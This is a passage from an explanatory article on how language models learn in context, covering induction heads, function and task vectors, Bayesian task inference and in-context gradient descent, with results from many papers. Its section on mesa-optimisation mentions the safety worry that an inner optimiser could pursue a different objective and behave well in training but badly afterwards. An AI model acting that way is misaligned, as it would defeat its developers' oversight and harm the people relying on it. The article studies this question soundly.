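The model learns a number s between 0 and 1 for each head. With this change, a head no longer needs a previous-token head to prepare its keys, so even a one-layer model can form induction heads. One-layer models showed the abrupt improvement that they otherwise never showed, and two-layer models showed it earlier.

The strongest evidence came from ablations, in which the team zeroed one head's output at a time while holding all attention patterns fixed. In small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing one of the other heads usually increased measured in-context learning, which is the difference in loss between early and late tokens. That difference can grow when a model gets worse at ordinary prediction, because the model then has more to gain from context.

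"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for large models, and it uses no more than 15 saved copies from each of their training runs, too few to show precisely when induction heads and in-context learning appeared. The paper also acknowledges that something else could explain why the two appeared together. Perhaps models learn at that point to combine heads across layers in general, and induction is only one of several mechanisms that result.

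The measure also poorly reflects how well a model learns from demonstrations. After the change, it was about 0.4 nats for every model, from two layers to forty, yet larger models are much better at learning a task from demonstrations. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens, which a comparison of tokens 50 and 500 cannot detect. A few short demonstrations can also fit into the first 50 tokens. The heads that most affect this measure may also differ from those that most affect few-shot tasks. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), removing induction heads lowered the token-loss measure more, while removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more.

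*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports ablations on a larger model, SpiritLM, which handles both speech and text. Zeroing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores substantially reduced in-context learning, while zeroing a comparison group without prefix matching slightly improved it. This is evidence that matching heads contribute causally to in-context learning in a model of practical size, at least on the task tested, but it doesn't show that they account for most of it.

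### Matching by meaning

An induction head compares vectors, which can match even when the tokens differ. Lower layers add information about meaning and context to the residual stream, and a head in the middle of the stack that reads this information can find an earlier passage similar to the current one and copy what followed. Olsson and colleagues write this as A* B* … A → B, where A* resembles A and B* resembles B.

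One of their tests used lines such as "April fish: 0" and "grey bird: 2". The label depends on two categories: a month with an animal is 0, a month with a fruit is 1, a colour with an animal is 2, and a colour with a fruit is 3. To label "January bird", the model should find an earlier line with a month and an animal. "April fish" matches both categories, while "grey bird" matches only the animal. If each shared category adds 2 to the attention score, "April fish" gets about seven times (e²) as much attention as "grey bird", even though "grey bird" contains the word "bird".

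A head in the 13-billion-weight model behaved much like this. On a range of similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on labels from the correct category. Even attention across the earlier labels would give about 25% if the categories were equally common. Another head attended to the matching words in English, French and German versions of a sentence. Both heads also had high prefix-matching scores on random tokens (0.94 and 0.85), so they were not a separate kind of head chosen to fit the theory. However, the translation head had a copying score of only 0.20, and Olsson and colleagues suspected that later layers had to process its output further. Both examples were picked by hand, and nobody ablated the heads.

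Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, ran the missing ablations in four models with about seven or eight billion weights each. They distinguished heads that copy the next token from heads that copy a whole word or name, such as "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". Using activation patching, they looked for heads that raised the probability of "ax" one step before the model had to write it, which suggests that these heads carry the whole word. These "concept induction heads" tended to attend to the last token of a word, while token induction heads attended to the next token to be copied. The top-ranked heads of the two kinds overlapped little.

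The team then gave the models a list of ten words followed by the start of a parallel list of translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. In Llama-2-7B, ablating concept heads reduced accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but didn't affect exact copying. After token heads were ablated, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. It could copy ordinary English words after either ablation, since it could do so by spelling or by meaning. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat. The two larger and newer Llama and OLMo models behaved similarly, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia.

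This is good evidence that large models copy meanings as well as tokens. It also complicates the 2022 account, in which the same heads do both literal and abstract matching. By the end of training, the two functions depended largely on different heads, although some heads take part in both, and some concept heads in OLMo had started as token heads.

Oskin's measurements show matching by meaning in ordinary prose. He selected 16 heads in Mistral-7B and used them to choose which earlier occurrence of the current word to continue from. This predicted the model's output better than choosing the occurrence with the longest matching run of words. In about a tenth of the cases where the rule made a prediction, the heads were right and the longest match was wrong. In roughly four-fifths of these, the chosen passage shared none of the immediately preceding tokens. For example, the heads continued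 "to pay the" from "to tell the coach", which came from the same scene. Oskin did not ablate any heads, so the model may have reached those predictions in another way.

The same study also tested questions that described an item in the text without sharing any content word with it. Models found the item at least 90% of the time when it was 1,000 tokens back, but almost never when it was 32,000 or 128,000 tokens back. Some of the models could still find it at those distances when the question contained an exact word from the item. Most prompts with demonstrations are too short for this to matter, but matching by meaning may fail in very long prompts.

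Exact induction also accounts for little of the attention in Mistral-7B. Only 1.7% went to the token after the last occurrence of the current one, excluding the tokens that heads attend to by default when there is nothing to copy. This is weak evidence against the theory, because novels contain much less repetition than lists of demonstrations, and a small amount of attention can change a prediction.

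### Answers that are not in the prompt

The main objection to the theory is that many answers never appear in the prompt. In "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →", the answer is "slow", which does not appear earlier and so cannot be copied. A head that matches the arrows would promote "cold" or "short" instead. Copying also cannot explain the word task in GPT-3, where the answer "succession" does not appear in any demonstration.

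The objection doesn't apply to classification. If the demonstrations label film reviews "positive" or "negative", the correct label for a new review already appears in the prompt, and a head that attends to similar reviews can copy their labels. Many standard few-shot tests have this form, so matching by meaning could account for much of measured in-context learning.

For other tasks, defenders of the theory can reply that a head copies a vector, which doesn't have to represent a particular token. Feucht and colleagues' translation task shows that copying a meaning can produce a token that is new to the prompt. The English word had not appeared earlier in that task either, but the concept heads carried the foreign word's meaning to the current position, and the model expressed it in English.

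This reply works well for translation, where the meaning stays the same, but less well for antonyms. Concept heads can supply "fast", and the ablations show that the model needed them for antonyms, but some other component has to turn it into "slow". The list format also gives concept heads more to do than an ordinary few-shot prompt would. With ten words in one list and the answers in another, the model must first find the right word, whereas in "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →" that word is right next to the arrow. The model can still use matching to predict that a single adjective should come next. But it must also work out from the pairs that it should give the opposite, and induction heads, as described so far, don't explain how it does that.

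## In-context learning as recognising the task

A second account of in-context learning holds that a model uses the demonstrations to recognise the task, then performs it using what it learned in training. In the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →", the demonstrations only have to establish that the task is to give opposites, because any large model will have already learned that "slow" is the opposite of "fast". On this account, attention heads in the early and middle layers read the demonstrations and write a compact representation of the task into the residual stream at the last position. Later layers then apply it to the new word. The answer comes from the weights, so it doesn't have to appear in the prompt.

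The best evidence for this account comes from moving the representation from one prompt to another. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first tried a crude version of this on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. They averaged the residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added this average at layer 12 while the model processed a new word without any demonstrations. The model gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

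### Extracting a function vector

The residual stream also contains much that has nothing to do with the task, so the team looked for the heads that bring the task information to the last position. For the antonym task, they collected prompts like the one above and kept those that the model answered correctly. They recorded the output of every head at the last token and averaged it over the prompts. For head k, task t and N prompts p:

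ā(k, t) = (1 / N) × Σ a(k, p)

The query word differs from prompt to prompt, so averaging largely removes information about particular words. It keeps what the prompts have in common, which includes the task but also the layout.

Next, they shuffled the labels, as in "hot → short, tall → cold, fast →". The prompt no longer shows a consistent rule, so "slow" becomes less likely. They ran the model on the shuffled prompt, patched in one head's antonym average, and measured how far this restored the right answer:

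effect of k = P(slow, with head k patched) − P(slow, without the patch)

If the patch raised the probability of "slow" from 5% to 12%, to take invented figures, the head's effect would be 0.07. The team did this for every head, averaged the effects over prompts and tasks, and ranked the heads. They kept the top 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, and the top 100 of 5,120 in the largest Llama 2 model. The function vector is the sum of these heads' averages:

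v(t) = Σ ā(k, t), over the top-ranked heads k

Every task uses the same heads, and only the heads' average outputs differ between tasks. The researchers applied the antonym vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt such as "fast →", about a third of the way through the model's layers.

The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, which include antonyms, capital cities and past tenses.

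| Model | No demonstrations | With vector | Shuffled labels | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only words that the model gets right with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J reached 46.1% with the vector and no demonstrations, and the Llama model reached 74.2%.

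The vector also works in ordinary sentences that look nothing like a list of demonstrations. GPT-J completed 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' with the antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it. The English–French vector sometimes had a wider effect than intended, and GPT-J continued the sentence in French after translating the word.

### More than a list of likely words

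The vector does more than make typical answers more likely, although on some tasks this accounts for much of its effect. Applying the logit lens to the vector for capital cities shows "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" among the top tokens. Todd and colleagues tested how much such tokens matter by building substitute vectors that give the same scores to the top 100 tokens as the real ones. Accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms, but only from 83.2% to 58.1% for capital cities. A substitute that matched the antonym vector's scores on all 50,000 or so tokens reached 39.6%, so the information is largely in the scores across the whole vocabulary rather than in the few words that the vector promotes most.

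Another possibility is that the vector is a fixed step from a word to its answer. For antonyms, this fails by simple algebra. If adding v to "big" gives "small", and adding v to "small" gives "big", then

big + v + v = big

and v must be zero. Some later, nonlinear computation must therefore combine the vector with the particular word. In agreement with this, the vector had almost no effect when the team added it in the late layers, where little computation remains.

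Function vectors can sometimes be combined as well. Given a list of countries, GPT-J can learn from demonstrations to name the capital of the last one. Todd and colleagues built a vector for this task out of three others:

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

GPT-J reached 60% with this sum, compared with 15% with a vector extracted from the task directly and 32% with ten demonstrations. It did much worse on other combinations, such as finding the antonym of the last word in a list, where the sum gave 7% and demonstrations gave 25%. The success with capitals suggests that, at least for that task, the model represents which item to use separately from what to do with it.

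### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found much the same thing independently, with a simpler method. They proposed that the model first compresses the demonstrations S into a vector θ, and then computes its answer from θ and the query x alone:

answer = f(x, θ), where θ = A(S)

A stands for the lower layers and f for the upper ones. In a normal prompt, both have access to the whole prompt, so the team had to separate them. They wrote "apple → red, lime → green, plum →", where "plum" is a dummy query, and saved the whole residual stream at the last arrow after layer L as θ. Then they ran the model on "corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's state at layer L with θ. If θ carries the rule, the model should answer "yellow".

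Across 18 tasks and models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, using a task vector in place of demonstrations kept about 80–90% of the accuracy achieved with demonstrations. With neither, the models reached only 10–20%. The best layer for the vector was at a similar intermediate depth in every model. Task vectors from different demonstrations of the same task were also more similar to each other than to vectors for other tasks. Applying the logit lens to the vector for French-to-English translation produced words such as "English" that did not appear in the prompt.

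A function vector is the sum of the outputs of selected attention heads and is added to the residual stream, while a task vector is the entire state at one position and replaces what was there. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) found that task vectors tended to work better at later layers. They suggest that replacing the state removes earlier results that adding a vector would leave in place. Replacement is therefore the stronger intervention, but it gives weaker evidence about which part of the state matters, because the saved state also contains everything else the model had computed at that position.

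### How single demonstrations add up

Neither of the 2023 papers explained how the vector forms. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied this mainly in Gemma 2, a model with about two billion weights. They extracted a function vector from each prompt separately instead of averaging over many. Then they blocked attention so that the last token could see only the query and one demonstration, and extracted a vector from that demonstration alone. Finally, they tried to rebuild the full vector as a weighted sum of the single ones:

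v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The coefficients depend only on a demonstration's place in the list and are the same for every prompt in a batch. The rebuilt vector had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real one (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle) and accounted for at least 87.5% of its variation. Adding the rebuilt vector to prompts without demonstrations recovered most of the real vector's effect.

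Some of this follows from how attention works, because a head's output is always a weighted sum over positions. But one set of coefficients also fits many prompts and all the selected heads together, which attention alone doesn't guarantee. Each demonstration seems to contribute its own estimate of the task, and the heads average these estimates.

The average gives more weight to demonstrations that reveal more about the task. If the task is to capitalise letters, "b → B" identifies it, but "B → B" would also fit plain copying. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts with two ambiguous demonstrations for every clear one. The heads gave more attention to the clear ones, and this preference became stronger when demonstrations could use information from earlier ones. The preference disappeared when the team replaced the ambiguous demonstrations' keys with keys from clear ones. Part of the selection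 therefore happens before the last token attends to the demonstrations, because their keys already distinguish the more useful ones.

### Heads that push against the right answer

The extraction procedure ranks heads by how much they help on average, which can hide disagreement between them. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for this disagreement in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each prompt gives four pairs of numbers labelled A or B and asks for the label of a fifth:

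```
3,5,A  1,2,B  4,5,A  2,3,B  6,3,
```

Here A means that the two numbers add up to more than 7, so the answer is A. One family of rules used comparisons like this one, and the other used divisibility of the sum. The study first selected heads whose output depended on the demonstration labels. It then used pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules to test whether each head moved the model towards the right label or away from it. Across the six combinations of model and rule family, it classified 54 heads as "writers", which support the right label, and 27 as "cancellers", which suppress it. These totals count a head twice if it qualified under both families.

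On 500 new prompts per combination, zeroing the cancellers always raised accuracy, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, while zeroing the writers lowered it by 0.6 to 23.4 points. In the smallest model, on the comparison rules, removing the writers lowered the log-odds of the right label by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised them by 0.29. Removing both changed almost nothing, so a researcher who ablated the whole group at once would have concluded that it played no part.

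The roles also depend on the task. One group of cancellers promoted the right answer in antonym tasks but still suppressed it in capital-city tasks. A head that belongs in a function vector because it helps on most tasks may therefore hurt performance on a particular one.

These are small models that could barely do the task. With all its heads intact, the smallest was right 54.6% of the time on the comparison rules, where guessing would give about 50%. Replacing the cancellers' outputs with their averages instead of zeros changed accuracy by −0.2 to +7.4 points. It is not known whether larger models that do a task well contain as much opposition between heads. The study does show that heads sensitive to the demonstrations don't all push the output in the same direction, so their sum is the net of opposing contributions.

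### One concept in three formats

If a function vector represents the idea of an antonym, it should be much the same however the prompt asks for one. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this with seven concepts, including antonyms, categories and plurals. They presented each concept in three formats: English word pairs, word pairs in another language, and English multiple-choice questions. They ran 50 prompts for each combination, 1,050 in total, through two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights.

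The format of the prompt affected function vectors more than the concept did. Vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when one came from word pairs and the other from multiple-choice questions. In the largest Llama model, vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90.

The team then searched for heads that do represent the concept regardless of format. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, then ranked the heads by how well this similarity matched whether the two prompts shared a concept. They call the sum of the top heads' outputs a concept vector. These heads lie in similar layers to the function-vector heads but are mostly different. The top five of each kind did not overlap in any model, and the top 20 had between zero and four heads in common.

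To compare the two kinds of vector, the researchers wrote prompts with three pairs of antonyms, two English–French translations, then a new word. After "salty →", the largest Llama model normally began the French translation. The table shows which token gained the most probability when they added an antonym vector taken from each format.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
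|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French word pairs | "su", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The token "su" begins the French word for "sweet", and answers in the multiple-choice prompts began with a bracket. So the function vector carried the language and layout of its source prompts as well as the concept. The concept vector was more consistent, but it had smaller effects over all the concepts and almost no effect in prompts without demonstrations.

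This complicates the claim that demonstrations make the model form an abstract idea of the task. The models contain fairly abstract representations of these concepts, but other heads have the largest causal effect on answers. Opiełka and colleagues also patched activations from one format into another, and again found that the function-vector heads had the largest effect, rather than the concept heads.

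Defenders of the account can accept this by saying that the model recognises a less abstract task, one that includes the format of the answer. Writing "an English word that means the opposite" is a different task from writing "a bracket, then the letter of the right option", so a representation that drives the output can be expected to include the format. Todd and colleagues' test of robustness fits this reading. They tried GPT-J's vectors on 20 other templates, which changed the prefixes and separators but not the kind of answer required. Average accuracy without demonstrations was 40.0%, against 57.5% with the original template.

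### Whether the model normally uses the vector

As with any steering, a vector that can make the model perform a task may not be what the model normally uses. Given real demonstrations, the model might instead compare the query with each one in turn.

The vector's origin partly answers this objection. Todd and colleagues summed outputs that the heads produce while the model answers antonym prompts, rather than searching for any direction that produces antonyms, so the information is at the right position during normal use. But other components could supply the same information, and patching the vector into a shuffled prompt shows only that it is sufficient there.

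Hendel and colleagues addressed the objection more directly by leaving the demonstrations for one task in the prompt and patching in the task vector for another. With demonstrations for "name the last item in the list" and the vector for "name the first", the model named the first item 78% of the time. With demonstrations for the past tense and the vector for "-ing" forms, it gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The upper layers could still attend to the demonstrations, but this had little effect on the output. The model had apparently extracted most of the task information from them by the middle layers.

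This result is good evidence that task information passes through the last position in simple tasks, but it comes from only three pairs of tasks. The patch replaced the whole state, so the result can't show that the information takes up only a small, separate part of it. Ablating the function-vector heads in prompts with intact demonstrations is a better test of whether the model normally uses them, and researchers have compared this with ablating induction heads.

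### Tasks with more than one rule

A single vector may also be too simple for some tasks. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that an injected task vector acts like one demonstration, formed by blending the real ones. They derived this for simplified transformers without softmax or MLPs. Such a model can predict an output by comparing the query x with each demonstrated input xᵢ and mixing the demonstrated outputs yᵢ accordingly:

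prediction = y₁(x₁ · x) + y₂(x₂ · x) + …

With one demonstration, only the first term is left, and every prediction points along y₁. If the task works in both directions, so that x should give y and y should give x, then both must lie on the same line, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the rule twice must lead back to x, so c² = 1, and either y = x or y = −x. A single vector should therefore be enough for copying, and perhaps for antonyms if opposites point in opposite directions, but not for any other two-way task.

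Results from Llama-7B largely agree. With ten demonstrations, the model switched letters from lower to upper case and back with perfect accuracy. With a task vector, it scored 91% on changing lower to upper case, 99% on the reverse, and 55% when the prompt could ask for either. It usually found the right letter but guessed the case. The expected exceptions, copying and antonyms, did better with the vector, scoring 98% and 73%, compared with 100% and 83% with demonstrations. Some of the other comparisons are less informative because the model did poorly on the two-way task even with demonstrations. For present and past tense, it scored 52% with demonstrations and 33% with the vector.

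The proof doesn't strictly apply to Llama, whose upper layers are nonlinear and could in principle respond to a single signal for "switch the case". So the 55% may mean that the model forms no such signal, or that the extraction procedure misses it. Dong and colleagues also tried injecting a separate vector at every arrow in a prompt that already had a few demonstrations. On two-way tasks with four demonstrations, Llama-13B's score rose slightly, from 67.2% without vectors to 70.4% with one and 72.5% with several.

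Tasks where the answer depends on the structure of the input cause similar trouble. Yanaka and Yamamoto gave models sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". Vectors for finding the negation word worked about 90% of the time in GPT-J and 80% in the newer Qwen3-4B. Vectors for finding the part of the sentence that the word negates worked between 0% and 50% of the time, even though the test included only sentences that the models got right with demonstrations.

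The most thorough comparison so far comes from Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*. They start from an exact identity. Let u′ be what a head would output if it could not attend to the demonstrations. Its output with demonstrations is then

u = w u′ + b

where w is the share of attention that stays on the rest of the prompt and b is what the head fetches from the demonstrations. A fixed vector can only stand in for b. The "task operator" stores averages of both w and b for every head, at positions throughout the query and the answer. Since w multiplies something that depends on the current input, the effect of the operator changes with the input. These are the results for Qwen3-8B with eight demonstrations:

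| Task | Demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to upper case | 100% | 94.5% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Translate a word | 68.8% | 49.2% | 36.7% | 67.2% |
| Reverse a list | 67.2% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% |
| Remove duplicates | 76.6% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 90.8% | 73.7% | 63.6% | 78.6% |

Without demonstrations or vectors, the model scored 58.8% in mathematics and 0% on the other tasks. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed only if it performs about as well as the demonstrations and better than the bare prompt. By this standard, Qwen3-8B forms a task vector for upper case but not for reversing a list. The function vector's 57.0% on duplicates is also unusually high, since it scored 2.3% in Llama 3.1 8B, where demonstrations scored 37.5%.

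Where the vector is applied matters, as well as its form. When Xiong and colleagues applied the operator in Qwen3-4B only at the fixed parts of the query's layout, accuracy stayed at 100% for changing to upper case but fell from 39.1% to 7.8% for reversing lists. For reversal, the demonstrations evidently also change how the model processes the items in the list, which a vector at the last position cannot reproduce.

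Xiong and colleagues compute the operator once from a set of demonstrations and then apply it to inputs that weren't used to construct it. Part of the original account therefore still holds, because even for reversing a list, much of what the model gets from demonstrations is reusable and doesn't depend on the particular query. But it is no longer compact, because the operator consists of separate numbers for every head at many positions and layers.

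## In-context learning as inference or optimisation

Identifying parts of a model such as induction heads and function vectors does not establish what procedure turns demonstrations into a prediction. There are two main proposals. In the Bayesian account, the demonstrations shift probability among tasks the model learned in training. In the other, the forward pass runs gradient descent to fit a small model to the demonstrations.

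### Updating the odds on a task

Suppose a prompt reads "2 → 4, 3 → 6, 4 →" and only two rules are possible, doubling and squaring. They start equally likely. Bayes' rule multiplies each rule's probability by how likely that rule makes each demonstration, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Let a demonstration have likelihood 0.9 under a rule it fits and 0.1 under a rule it doesn't fit. The first demonstration fits both rules, because doubling and squaring both turn 2 into 4, so the odds stay even. The second fits only doubling:

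P(doubling) = (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.09) = 0.9

Another demonstration, 5 → 10, would raise this to about 0.99. The prediction averages over the rules instead of picking one. If 8 and 16 are the only possible answers to the query 4, the probability of 8 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Xie and colleagues replace the two rules with a large family of "concepts", whose starting probabilities come from the training data:

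p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt), summed over concepts

A language model has a reason to learn this, because most documents stick to one kind of content, and inferring that kind from the earlier words makes the next word easier to predict. In the paper's simplified training data, each document has one concept, which sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each one. For example, biographies tend to go from name to nationality to occupation. A prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian" follows the same step from name to nationality, so a model that infers the concept will continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

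Such a prompt is still an odd document, since no biography goes from "German" straight to a new person. Xie and colleagues' main result is a proof that the inference can still succeed. After n demonstrations, the weight of a rival concept relative to the right one is e^(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration. In the example above, r is about −1.1 for squaring, so its relative weight after two demonstrations is e^(−2.2), or about 0.11, which matches the ratio of 0.09 to 0.81. If r stays negative for every rival, their weights shrink towards zero as demonstrations are added. This happens when each demonstration reveals more about the concept than the unnatural transitions obscure. If the concepts are too similar for this, the error still falls as the demonstrations get longer, so the inputs themselves contain information about the task.

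They also trained small networks on synthetic documents of this kind. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, and in-context learning depended on the documents having underlying concepts. The order of the demonstrations affected the answers, and in some settings a prompt with no demonstrations did better than one with a few, as Brown and colleagues had seen in GPT-3. LSTMs, an older type of network without a transformer's attention layers, also learned in context, so the theory can't depend on any particular attention head. The theory is a mathematical version of task recognition. A function vector might encode the result of the update, but the theory doesn't require one.

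### One gradient step as one attention layer

Gradient descent measures how a model's error changes as each weight changes, then moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. The simplest case is a model with one weight, W, that predicts Wx for an input x. For N demonstrations, the mean squared loss, halved to keep the algebra tidy, is

L(W) = (1 / 2N) × Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

Its slope is (1/N) × Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. A step of size η subtracts η times this slope from W. Starting from W = 0, the new weight is

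W = (η / N) × Σ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for a query x is

Wx = (η / N) × Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

An attention head without the softmax computes a sum of the same form, in which each value is multiplied by the match between its key and the query:

output = Σ valueᵢ (keyᵢ · query)

The two formulas are identical if the key is xᵢ, the value is yᵢ, the query is x and the output is scaled by η/N.

For the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.4, the slope of the loss at a weight of zero is (−2 − 8)/2 = −5. The weight becomes 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the prediction for the query 3 is 6. The attention layer computes 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 6. It computes the weight's effect on the query without computing the weight itself.

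*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) works out this match for inputs and outputs with many dimensions and gives explicit weight matrices for it. The layer also subtracts the fitted model's prediction from each demonstration's target, so a second layer can take a second step. With a step size of 0.2, the first layer reaches a weight of 1 and answers 3, leaving targets of 2 − 1 = 1 and 4 − 2 = 2. The second layer adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, for a total of 4.5, the same as two ordinary gradient steps. Further layers would bring the answer closer to 6.

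This construction leaves out the softmax and puts each input and its answer in the same token. In an ordinary prompt, an input and its answer occupy separate positions, so an earlier layer has to bring them together. When the team trained a two-layer model on separate tokens, the first layer learned to copy information from the neighbouring position, and the model's accuracy matched that of one gradient step, not two. This training succeeded only with a softmax in the first layer. The copying resembles that of a previous-token head in an induction circuit.

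Akyürek and colleagues proposed a similar idea in parallel, but their construction is more complicated and needs several layers for one step. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), which reviews this work, they showed that transformers trained on linear regression can emulate both gradient descent and ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights.

### What trained toy models do

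A transformer's weights can be constructed so that it runs gradient descent, but a trained transformer might work differently. To test this, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks. Each task had ten demonstrations, each pairing ten input numbers with one output. On 10,000 new tasks, the layer's predictions were almost the same as those of one gradient step with a tuned step size. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets gave a layer that performed equally well.

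The trained layer also lost accuracy outside its usual input range, just as gradient descent did. In the example above, a step size of 0.4 suits the inputs 1 and 2. If the inputs double to 2 and 4 and the targets double to 4 and 8, the best weight is still 2, but the same step size gives a weight of 8.

Deeper linear models did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Their behaviour was close to a variant the team named GD++, which also shrinks the inputs between steps along the directions in which they vary most, so that one step size suits all directions better. Matching a model that applied one layer twice required tuning one extra number. Matching a model with five separate layers required a step size and a transformation strength for each layer, ten numbers in all. Models with a softmax and the usual rescaling steps also came close to gradient descent, but the match was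 worse and required slight changes to the architecture.

All these models were trained specifically to learn from demonstrations, whereas language models are only trained to predict text. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* by training models on next-token prediction, with vectors as tokens. In the simplest task, each sequence had its own random matrix, and each vector was that matrix times the previous vector, plus noise. To predict well, a model had to estimate the matrix from the sequence so far.

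In seven-layer transformers with softmax attention and MLPs, the first layer learned to store the previous vector alongside the current one, and a linear probe could recover the previous vector almost perfectly. This gives later layers a set of input-output pairs to learn from. From the second layer up, replacing any single softmax layer with a linear layer trained to imitate it hardly affected the loss, provided the vectors had enough dimensions.

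For deeper models, the team proposed an algorithm that uses most layers to rescale the inputs, after which a single gradient step gives nearly the best linear fit. With one weight, this rescaling means dividing by the average of x². For inputs 1 and 2, that average is 2.5, and 1/2.5 is 0.4, which is why the example reached the right weight in one step. As context grew, transformers with three and seven layers improved in almost the same way as the algorithm did with three and seven steps, respectively. The researchers tuned the algorithm for accuracy, not to match the transformers, so the close match is stronger evidence than if they had fitted the algorithm to the transformers' results.

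These models also made better predictions than induction heads could. An induction head averages what followed the earlier vectors most similar to the current one, but in many dimensions, few vectors are close to it. This method's error grew with the number of dimensions, while the error of a fitted linear rule barely changed.

Without further training, the models could learn regression tasks from demonstrations, but imperfectly, because the first layer paired every token with the next. In "2 → 4, 3 → 6", such a mechanism would also treat 4 → 3 as a demonstration. As a result, the error rose briefly before it fell, an effect known in large language models as early ascent. Adding a trained separator token between demonstrations reduced the problem.

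### Optimising over a prompt without having goals

Von Oswald and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimiser, a term from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Training is the base optimiser, which adjusts the network's weights, and a mesa-optimiser is an optimisation procedure that training has produced inside the network. This matters to AI safety because the inner procedure's objective could differ from the one the developers trained for. A system that pursued such an objective in the world could behave well in training and badly afterwards.

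The optimisation in these experiments is much narrower. It adjusts the weights of a small linear model, held in the transformer's activations, to reduce the squared error on the examples in the prompt. With one linear layer, this adjustment is a weighted sum that equals a gradient step. It doesn't compare possible actions or predict their consequences. If the demonstrations change from doubling to tripling, the same layers fit tripling, and the procedure favours neither rule. The fitted model also disappears when the prompt ends, so it can't preserve a preference from one conversation to the next.

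A model could still have persistent goals for other reasons, and regression experiments are not evidence against that. They show that training can produce an optimiser, which is one part of what Hubinger and colleagues described, in a setting where the optimiser's objective serves next-token prediction. Von Oswald and colleagues call their result a "concrete toy model" and say the phenomenon needs more study outside controlled experiments.

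### Starting points and mirror descent

The derivation above started from a weight of zero, as though no answer were more likely than another before the first demonstration. Pretraining would usually make some answers more likely. If gradient descent starts from W = 1, one step of size 0.2 on the same two demonstrations gives 1.5, compared with 1 when it starts from zero. When the steps are few and small, the prediction stays near the starting point, which therefore acts much like a prior.

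Earlier results for linear transformers covered only gradient descent starting from zero. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves that a multi-layer transformer can run several steps from any starting point. The starting point is also the subject of a workshop paper, *The initialization determines whether in-context learning is gradient descent* (2025). *Learning without training* (2025) describes the effect of context as an implicit change to a model's weights. In a simplified linear setting, this change equals one gradient step over all the demonstrations at once. The paper presents this as an existence proof that the model can do this, not as evidence that language models do.

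*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) extends the idea from fitting numbers to predicting symbols. In its generated sequences, each token depends on one of the last m tokens, chosen at random. The probabilities of these choices, called mixture weights, differ from sequence to sequence, so a model has to infer them from context. Each token tends to lead to the same tokens in every sequence, so the model can store these tendencies in its own weights.

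The mixture weights have to be positive and sum to one, which an ordinary gradient step could violate. Mirror descent avoids this by multiplying the weights instead of adding to them, then rescaling. Starting from equal weights, one step works like this:

1. For every token in the sequence, calculate how likely each of the m earlier positions is to have produced it.
2. Add up these probabilities for each distance back.
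3. Put the totals through a softmax to get the new mixture weights.

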